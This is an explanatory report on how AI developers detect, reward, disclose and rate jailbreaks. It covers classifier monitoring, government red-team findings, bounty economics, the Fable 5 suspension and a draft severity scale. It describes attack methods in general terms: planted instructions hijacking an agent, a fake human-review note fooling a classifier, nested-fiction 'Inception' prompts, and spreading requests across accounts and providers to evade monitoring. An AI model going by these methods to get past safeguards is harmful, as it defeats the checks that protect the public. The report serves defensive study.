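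OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage safeguard applied to all conversations with GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier first flags content about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model that reasons about OpenAI's policy then examines the flagged content and can block the answer. On OpenAI's test set, the two stages together caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases.

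This system works in real time, and OpenAI deliberately filled the test set with difficult cases, so the figures don't measure how well its offline analysis performs on ordinary traffic. Still, 99% is probably a generous assumption for cybersecurity, where the system missed about one case in five. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate with these figures, so it is impossible to work out how many harmless conversations its staff would have to read.

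### Looking at the whole account

An adversary who needs help for weeks will probably have many dangerous conversations, which gives the developer more than one chance to notice. Suppose the 10 million daily conversations come from 15 million accounts that each have 20 conversations a month, and reviewers look only at accounts with at least three flagged conversations in a month. If false alarms happened at random, only about 17 harmless accounts a month would reach that threshold.

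This rule can work even with a poor detector. If a jailbreak left the detector catching only 30% of dangerous conversations, an adversary who had 20 of them in a month would still have a 96% chance of being flagged at least three times.

In practice, the detector's mistakes are not independent, although both calculations assume they are. If 15,000 of the users are specialists such as virologists, who discuss viruses every week, and the detector wrongly flags one in ten of their conversations, about 4,800 of them will reach three flags in a month. The reviewers would again spend nearly all their time on innocent people. Misses also repeat, because a universal jailbreak keeps working, and a detector that it fools completely will miss all 20 conversations.

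Account history is therefore most useful when the developer combines it with other information. OpenAI escalates accounts that pass certain risk thresholds for deeper automated review and, in some cases, staff review. It looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits, and some of its automated systems search across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Depending on the result, OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, or suspend or ban it. It may also invite the user to apply for its trusted access programme, which gives the virologist a way to avoid triggering further alerts.

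Many people use a model through another company's app, and the model's developer may see all of that app's traffic as coming from one customer. OpenAI lets these companies attach a safety identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can trace misuse to one end user and act against that person without cutting off the app's other users.

### Forums, black markets and leaked keys

Threat intelligence is information about what adversaries are doing, and much of it comes from outside the developer's own systems. Anthropic hired firms to watch public forums for universal jailbreaks that work on questions about weapons, as well as the black markets where people sell jailbreaks. These firms may find a technique before it is widely used. They can also find one that all the developer's detectors miss, since they don't need to recognise it in the traffic.

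Jailbreaks reported by hired investigators still need testing. A forum post may describe a trick that stopped working months ago, or one that makes a model swear but not explain how to culture a pathogen. Investigators also see only the markets they can enter. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak would stay secret on the black market only if sellers dealt exclusively with people who wouldn't report it, even to claim a bounty. It thought this would leave a fairly select group of buyers, whose purchases would add to their risk of detection. Restricting sales in this way makes it harder for a novice to buy a lasting jailbreak and for an investigator to see the sale.

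The same firms look for leaked API keys. An API key is a long password that lets a customer's software use the model, and programmers sometimes publish one by accident along with their code. Anthropic is particularly concerned about keys belonging to organisations that it has exempted from its classifiers, because a thief who has one doesn't need a jailbreak. Once the company knows about a leak, it can cancel the key without retraining anything. But the firms may not find a stolen key if the thief never advertises it, so Anthropic also monitors how its exempt customers use the model.

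### What government testers found

Developers also try to find jailbreaks before adversaries do. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and said it would continue the search after release. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With all safeguards in place, the jailbreak at first let an attacker solve 10.0% of the tasks, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

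That result applies to one attack. AISI, the British institute that built the cyber ranges, tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, in several rounds. OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to AISI's reports, but according to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They appeared to leave the model as capable as before on public tests of offensive hacking.

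By the July 2026 launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. The public details come from OpenAI, as AISI's blog had listed no post about these tests by late October.

An ordinary adversary would probably need more than a few hours. AISI could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Someone without that information has to guess why an attempt failed. But AISI succeeded in every round, even after OpenAI had responded to the earlier ones, which suggests that a few fixes will not eliminate all jailbreaks.

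Four private organisations began testing the same safeguards on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI said it had mitigated all their findings before launch. It published the system card on 9 July, so none of those fixes can have taken much longer than five weeks. The public had no chance to use the jailbreaks before they were fixed.

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and use a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in the released product. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack succeeded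 about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. This shows that a developer can act very quickly on a clear report from a trusted tester. The case is weaker evidence of how quickly a developer can fix a jailbreak, because part of the attack relied on conventional software flaws, which engineers can often correct directly. The one business day is also counted from CAISI's report, so it excludes the time between the product's release and the discovery, when a capable attacker could have found the same flaws.

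AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was closer to ordinary jailbreak repair. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. OpenAI did not say how long each repair took.

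Some of AISI's findings were configuration faults in OpenAI's products that could let harmful content in or out without triggering any moderation. A developer that relies on monitoring will have particular trouble finding such faults, because they leave no flags to review. Testing the whole product from the outside is a better way to find them.

By the end of this period, AISI thought that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak that evaded all of them took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but AISI expected that under normal conditions, usage monitoring would probably flag a person making so many attempts, and OpenAI would eventually ban them. A developer might therefore catch the person before the jailbreak works, which is a good reason to watch failed attempts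 as closely as successful ones. Watching failed attempts does not protect against someone who buys a finished jailbreak and does not need to experiment.

Anthropic gave both government bodies access to several versions of its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two bodies found weaknesses both before and after deployment. A false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the content got past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched this. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the detectors missed, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to try to remove the whole class of weakness. They had also built a system that automatically improved a weaker jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve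 its safeguards when it published the account in September 2025.

Anthropic gave no repair times for any of these. The government bodies' statements add little detail. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but refers readers to the companies for the findings. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, also refers readers to the companies' posts for the "concrete security improvements" that followed CAISI's work. The companies' own accounts are therefore the public's main source of information about these weaknesses.

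Sometimes the government learns of a jailbreak from someone else. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with the strongest safeguards it had yet applied to a model. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed those safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If so, the bypass would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary debugging through monitoring, and researchers who deliberately probe the limits were more likely to notice it.

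Anthropic suspended the model for all users, trained a new classifier against the technique and restored access on 1 July. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extremely strong. Anthropic also announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. That should mean reports are read sooner after they arrive, but it won't help when a report goes to somebody else first.

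### What monitoring cannot see

An adversary can evade a review of account history by spreading conversations across several accounts. In the earlier example, reviewers looked at accounts with three flagged conversations. A person who divides 20 dangerous conversations equally among ten accounts has only two on each, so none can reach the threshold. The developer may be able to link the accounts through a shared payment card or network address, but a careful adversary will avoid sharing either.

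Spreading the work across several companies is harder to counter. Someone could put some questions to Claude and others to ChatGPT, and save the most incriminating ones for an open-weight model on their own computer. Each company would see only part of the project, and no developer would see what happened on that computer. Anthropic designed its classifiers to block attempts to piece together harmless-looking answers, and so thought it unlikely that anyone would get much help that way, but the classifiers can screen only the questions sent to Anthropic.

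A developer may also be unable to inspect some of its traffic afterwards. Many customers use models through a cloud company's platform, which may have its own safeguards and data rules. Anthropic's 2025 standard required the company to show that its protections worked there too, and the company documented this internally but kept the details confidential. Other customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts and outputs after processing, apart from stated exceptions. Real-time classifiers can still block a harmful answer in this traffic. If a jailbreak gets past them and no exception applies, offline detectors have no stored conversation to analyze, and the developer must learn of the jailbreak from another source.

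## Do bounties bring jailbreaks in before adversaries use them?

Bounties can bring in jailbreaks that a developer's own monitoring misses. When Anthropic announced the return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it wanted to work with its safety partners to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious actors could use them. A bounty helps only if skilled people take part and report what they find, and the company acts on their reports.

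### How a jailbreak bounty works

Suppose the bakery's owner offers a reward to anyone who can get the secret recipes out of her chatbot. If she pays for every recipe, she will have to review many small tricks that each reveal only one. So she picks eight recipes and pays the full reward only for a trick that reveals all of them. She checks the answers against her own recipe book, because the chatbot sometimes invents recipes. Before paying the winner, she asks them to promise not to tell anyone about the trick until she has fixed the chatbot.

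AI companies run their bounties in much the same way. The company specifies which model, safeguards and kinds of harm the bounty covers. Participants typically try to get answers to a fixed set of forbidden questions, and graders check the answers for the details that an unguarded model would supply. The company pays according to the result and may require the finder to keep it confidential.

The bounty programme Anthropic described in May 2025 paid $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks that got information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons past its real-time classifiers. Better answers and more universal jailbreaks earned higher rewards, so participants had a reason to concentrate on the threat that worried Anthropic most.

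Paying more for universal jailbreaks can delay reports. A participant whose jailbreak works on three questions may earn more by withholding it until it works on eight, and it stays unpatched in the meantime. A developer can reduce the delay by paying part of the bounty for an early partial report and the rest if the finder later extends the jailbreak.

### The public challenge of 2025

Anthropic's best evidence on how much work a universal jailbreak takes came from its 2025 public challenge, which had eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four completed all eight. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

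Even these jailbreaks needed adjusting for each new question. Participants who already had seven answers spent at least three more hours on the last one, and they needed at least 40 rounds of grader feedback on the sixth. A novice who copied one of these techniques from a forum would have no grader feedback on which details were missing, so the challenge probably made the attack easier than it would be in practice.

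Other features of the challenge made the safeguards look stronger than the ones Anthropic later deployed. The company warned that its production classifiers were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives, both of which could make them easier to bypass. Few people had practised against classifiers at the time, and Anthropic expected attackers to adapt.

An earlier Anthropic study had an even more encouraging result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The company invited 405 people to attack a previous version of the classifiers. In more than 3,000 hours of combined effort, nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the guarded model about as informative as an unguarded one. That averages only about seven and a half hours per invited person, while the winners of the public challenge needed at least 33. Some people surely worked much longer, but most probably stopped well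 before 33 hours.

By May 2025, the bounty and other red-teaming of the newer safeguards had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes available for all of them. In later tests, the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tried in 2026 got past Anthropic's deployed classifier nearly every time, and the British government's testers often needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards. The government testers had inside information that ordinary bounty participants lack, but 50 hours is no longer a safe estimate of how long a skilled attacker would need.

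On 30 June 2026 Anthropic said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The public had access to the model for only about three days before its suspension. Specialists had continued to attack it, so the result has some value, but one of the 2025 winners, working eight hours a day, would have needed more than three days.

### Is $26,000 enough?

Anthropic reasoned that if a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak, a $26,000 reward works out to $520 an hour. That is very good pay for someone who knows they will succeed.

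Participants don't know this when they start. An expert who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere gives up $5,000 by spending 50 hours on the bounty, so trying for the top reward makes financial sense only if they have at least a 19% chance of winning it. With a 5% chance, the expected pay is $26 an hour. In the public challenge, about 1.2% of the people who passed the first question answered all eight. Many of the others probably gave up early and would have had better odds if they had persisted, but no expert could have been confident of a 19% chance from those results.

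The lowest reward, $1,500, would pay just $30 an hour for 50 hours' work. Bug bounties also commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a participant can find a flaw and still earn nothing.

People also take part for reasons other than money. Valen Tagliabue, who specialises in manipulating chatbots emotionally, tells developers about the jailbreaks he finds. The Greek magazine article *Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα* (LiFO) reports that he does this mainly to make AI systems safer. Tagliabue also won HackAPrompt, a jailbreaking contest that some large AI companies helped to fund. Το Βήμα's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026) reports that 30,000 people entered within a year. It also reports that a Californian, David McCarthy, runs a group of almost 9,000 jailbreakers who share and discuss techniques.

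These numbers suggest that developers have many potential participants, although few may have the skill or patience to break a well-defended system. Groups like McCarthy's can also compete with a bounty, because someone who wants recognition gets it immediately by showing a new trick to thousands of fellow enthusiasts, while a confidential report may impress only a few employees.

Anthropic has since extended its bounties beyond weapons. When it announced Fable 5's return, it also announced a programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports from security researchers. The announcement did not include reward amounts.

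### Jailbreaks that earn nothing

OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its public Safety Bug Bounty, which it opened in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that the programme pays for other kinds of misuse and safety failure, including agent hijacking if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of ways to evade account suspensions and bans.

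OpenAI occasionally runs private jailbreak campaigns that researchers must apply to join, including ones on biological risk in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The 2025 ChatGPT Agent campaign offered $25,000, close to Anthropic's top reward, to the first person to get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions with one universal jailbreak. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

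A company has a practical reason to leave most jailbreaks out of a public bounty. In 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six AI models. More than 80% of their attacks on Google and OpenAI models succeeded, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. Their prompts for misinformation worked every time on Meta's and DeepSeek's chatbots. If OpenAI paid even $100 for each such success, it would receive an enormous number of reports and learn little from most of them.

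Private campaigns avoid this flood, but they run for a limited time and reach fewer people. Someone who discovers a biology jailbreak between campaigns can still report it, but has less reason to expect payment. A biology campaign also doesn't reward hacking jailbreaks, although the exposure window has to be shortest for hacking.

*Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 November that OpenAI was raising its bug bounty rewards for security researchers. OpenAI handles security vulnerabilities and AI safety problems in separate programmes, so higher rewards for vulnerabilities would not bring in more jailbreak reports unless the company also changed what it pays for.

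### What silence means

A steady supply of bounty reports suggests that the safeguards are weaker than the developer assumed. A period without reports is harder to interpret.

Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours of combined effort on average, and that 100 skilled people each spend ten hours a month trying. The developer should receive about one report a month. If discoveries happen at random, the chance of three months without a report is only about 5%, so a gap that long would be good evidence that the system had become harder to break.

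Now suppose 80 of these people lose interest because the pay is poor. The system is as easy to break as before, but the chance of a quarter with no reports rises to about 55%. A narrow scope can have the same effect if people leave for programmes that pay for a wider range of findings.

Silence is more dangerous when people find jailbreaks but don't report them. If all 100 keep working but half of the finders don't report what they find, there is a 22% chance of a quarter with no reports. By the end of that quarter, people would hold an average of one or two unreported universal jailbreaks. The developer couldn't distinguish this case from the others by the lack of reports alone.

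A developer therefore needs to measure participants' effort as well as count their reports. It can count attempts on the bounty system, ask participants to log their hours, and pay some experts by the hour whether or not they succeed. Hourly pay also removes most of the risk of unpaid work, which may discourage experts from taking part. These measures don't show how many people work on jailbreaks outside the programme.

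### Keeping or selling a jailbreak

The Spokesman-Review reports that some people who discover a jailbreak keep it secret so they can use it before AI companies fix it. Others try to make money from jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a free tutorial on getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus. By 21 June he was advertising a tool that used the jailbreaks to scan websites for vulnerabilities. He claimed to have bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4.

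Trim's case shows that bounties can leave out the jailbreaks criminals want. Anthropic's weapons bounty didn't cover hacking, and the HackerOne programme it announced on 30 June was for Fable 5, while Trim's tool ran on Opus 4.8. The case doesn't show that selling jailbreaks pays well. Trim gave the techniques away at first, and his offer of free access to the first 50 testers suggests that he was still looking for customers.

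Someone who reports a jailbreak is paid once, but a seller can keep charging for the same technique until it stops working. A seller with 50 customers who each pay $100 a month would need the jailbreak to last more than five months to earn $26,000. If the developer patched it after ten days, the seller would have made about $1,700, slightly more than Anthropic's lowest reward. Fast patching therefore makes reporting more attractive relative to selling.

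This works less well against a seller with one rich buyer. If the buyer pays $100,000 in advance, the seller keeps the money even if the jailbreak is patched early. One careful buyer is also less likely to expose the jailbreak than 50 careless ones.

No plausible reward would persuade an adversary who wants to build a weapon to hand over a jailbreak, so a bounty works against them only if somebody else reports the same technique first. Suppose bounty hunters as a group take a month on average to find any particular technique and the adversary takes a year, with discoveries again happening at random. The hunters would find it first about 92% of the time. But the adversary needs only one technique. If the system had ten and both sides were looking for all of them, the hunters would have only about a 45% chance of finding every one before the adversary did.

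### Who may publish, and when

Companies want people who find a jailbreak to keep it confidential. They have a strong case for weapons-related jailbreaks, because Anthropic considered a public jailbreak the most likely route to harm, and copying a published technique takes no skill. But a non-disclosure agreement with no end date can also prevent the finder from warning anyone if the company never fixes the problem, so participants who sign one have to trust the company to fix it.

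The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, which the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University applied to jailbreaks in April 2025. The center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked on several companies' products. One, called "Inception", asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then leads it into a second one, where it behaves as if it had no safeguards. The center credited the researcher David Kuszmar with reporting Inception and said that various affected companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks.

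A shared coordinator is useful because one jailbreak often works on many models. A company's bounty gives the finder a reason to tell that company but not its competitors, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid the finder from telling them. An adversary could then keep using the jailbreak on the competitors' models after the first company had patched it.

Even well-meaning researchers could also lose their accounts or be sued, because trying to jailbreak a model may break the developer's terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do such research in good faith and follow agreed rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed that developers set up broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours. It also called for standard reports for AI flaws and better ways to share each report with everyone it might affect.

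One objection to a broad safe harbour is that adversaries could pose as researchers. A user flagged for repeatedly attacking a developer's biology safeguards could claim to be testing them. Asking researchers to register first, or giving them separate test accounts, would make this excuse much harder to use, but it would also exclude some people who find a jailbreak by accident or prefer to stay anonymous.

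Some people who find jailbreaks don't want to publish them. In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have found a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it. Withholding a jailbreak from the public keeps it from novices, but also prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

### Reports that don't lead to a fix

A jailbreak can keep working even after it is widely known. Futurism reported that researchers at Ben-Gurion University tested a technique discovered more than seven months earlier and found that it still worked on many leading chatbots.

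A developer may leave a loophole open because closing it would block legitimate work. In spring 2026, researchers at the cybersecurity firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if they said they were testing its defences. They told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later, according to The Spokesman-Review. Closing it might have stopped some intruders, but it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own networks. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Claude's protections have many layers and that bypassing one doesn't bypass the others. This answer is reasonable if another layer would stop a real intruder in time, but the spokesperson offered no evidence that one would.

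A complaint from December 2026 is harder to explain as a trade-off. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a security researcher had told Anthropic about two Claude jailbreaks, which the company marked "resolved". Days before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he retried one and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says the company didn't answer his reports.

The researcher who retested the jailbreak, which is called Inception, is probably Kuszmar. *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), published in IEEE Spectrum in July and linked by iGuRu.gr, describes jailbreaks that worked on nearly all major language models. If Inception is the technique that the CERT Coordination Center described, it still worked more than 19 months after the centre made it public.

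This is one researcher's account, and it doesn't establish that the jailbreak could help anyone build a weapon. According to iGuRu.gr, his jailbreaks got various models to produce answers including instructions for petrol bombs, methamphetamine and a uranium enrichment plant. The first two are outside the weapons domain that Anthropic's strongest classifiers cover. General advice about uranium enrichment would be much closer to it, but could still be far less than a novice would need.

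The word "resolved" is a problem however severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic may have fixed an older model and released a newer one with the same weakness, or it may have closed the report without a lasting fix. It could have caught either mistake by rerunning the original prompts, which is much easier than anticipating a new variation. The team that watches Anthropic's main submission channels around the clock should have seen a report sent there, but reading a report promptly doesn't ensure that anyone replies or checks the fix. Researchers who hear nothing back have less reason to report the next jailbreak privately.

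## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

A developer that receives a jailbreak report has to decide how urgent it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the severity of one jailbreak and had no shared scale for rating it. The public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and Anthropic then drafted a scale.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

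The bypass that Amazon's researchers found made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the ban as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

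Most public accounts of the officials' reasoning are second-hand. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* relays Anthropic's statement that the government cited national security and a jailbreak that involved asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. CNAS reports that the administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and withdraw the model. Officials therefore seem to have objected to the speed of Anthropic's response as well as the jailbreak.

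Officials had some reason for caution. Three days after the release, they could not be sure that Amazon's researchers had found everything their technique could do. A technique that gets past part of a safeguard may get past the rest with a little more work, and only safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its documentation for Fable 5 that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days.

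Anthropic called the finding narrow and gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an adversary nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

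Anthropic showed the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bug bounty programme, and asked for her assessment. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* quotes her description of the experiment. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues. They then asked it to "fix this code", and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

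Moussouris argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the model's ability to answer them without making it worse at fixing bugs. Techzine's *Fix this code* reports her conclusion that no jailbreak had occurred. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, so few people could check her account. Her account also seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's complaint, quoted by CNAS, that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence". Both could be true if officials had described something beyond the paper, but it is unclear from either account whether they did.

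Moussouris also signed an open letter that security experts published on 14 June. SC Media counted 126 signatures and named Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, as the letter's leader. The signatories argued that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review, that other models had similar abilities, and that the ban took good tools away from defenders. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* that they asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks.

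Many of the signatories use AI models for security work every day, so they are well placed to judge what other models can do. But if Moussouris was right that no other outside expert had read the paper, the other signatories were relying on secondhand descriptions of the jailbreak. The signatories also called the Mythos models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which contradicts Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.

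### The safety margin

Whether Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5 depends on what its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin, and the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

Soon after the relaunch, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should and should not block:

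| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
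| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

"Dual use" means that attackers and defenders want the same help. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its network and report the weak points, would ask a model many of the same questions as a criminal. Anthropic can't tell from the request alone which of them is asking, so it blocks both for now.

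The margin makes some successful jailbreaks nearly harmless. Suppose the bakery's chatbot refuses all questions about ginger, although its owner wants to protect only the recipes. A customer who tricks it into explaining how to store ginger biscuits gets past the block without learning a recipe. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A trick that reveals only the ginger biscuit recipe is a narrow harmful jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would reveal nearly all the recipes.

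Anthropic rated all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor. That rating fits the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which other models could also find. The exploit demonstration is harder to rate, because Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The demonstration was outside the safety margin if judged by the type of output, but trivial if judged by how much it added to what other models offered. The purpose of the code doesn't settle the rating, since a script that tests a repair often has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop.

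Moussouris and Anthropic therefore disagree less than it first appears. She judged the request by its purpose and considered it ordinary defensive work. Anthropic agreed that the work was routine, but it counted the technique as a bypass because its classifiers were supposed to block the behaviour as a precaution. Techzine agreed in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

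Anthropic typically rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because they give an attacker only limited help. This makes sense for a novice who needs answers to dozens of questions about a weapon, but less sense for hacking, where one working exploit from a narrow jailbreak may be enough.

The boundary between narrow and universal is also vague. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines a universal jailbreak as one that works reliably across a wide range of prompts, but gives no numerical threshold. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of published techniques on each of four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro,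 but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A fixed threshold lets outsiders compare models, though a jailbreak that works on 74% of requests is hardly less dangerous than one that works on 76%. A zero in FAR.AI's results also doesn't show that a model has no universal jailbreaks. AISI had found them for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its testing, using more skill and inside information than FAR.AI's basic attacks required.

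### The patch and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide some information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other ways of making a similar request.

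When a request is blocked, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so an adversary who repeated Amazon's experiment after the patch might get much the same help from it. This supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak added little, but it also means the patch removed little danger, unless the technique could have unlocked more than the researchers demonstrated.

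The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Both are on Anthropic's list of benign uses, which the classifiers aren't supposed to block. Anthropic promised to reduce these false positives but didn't publish their rate, so outsiders can't compare the disruption the patch causes with its benefit.

In Anthropic's summary, CAISI considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That view concerns the safeguards as a whole. It doesn't establish how severe this jailbreak was, because a system can be very hard to break and still have one serious gap.

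The episode is unusual as an example of remediation because the suspension came before the patch and ended the exposure window after three days at most. Withdrawing a model stops every jailbreak at once, but it also cuts off every legitimate user. A developer needs a good estimate of severity to decide whether withdrawal is justified.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Glasswing partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to find its level.

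| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
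| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Anyone can find it online |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could give a professional hacker a large advantage but take so much skilled prompting that few professionals could use it. Such a jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

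Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores can produce such a scale. If, for example, each extra point on any axis doubled the danger, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be eight times as dangerous. Two points for breadth and one for discoverability would count the same as three for capability gain.

The exception is a jailbreak with zero capability gain. The grader stops there and records CJS-0, even if the technique is easy to use and already widely shared on forums. A zero on any other axis doesn't settle the rating. For example, a secret technique scores zero for discoverability but can still reach a higher level because of the capability it unlocks.

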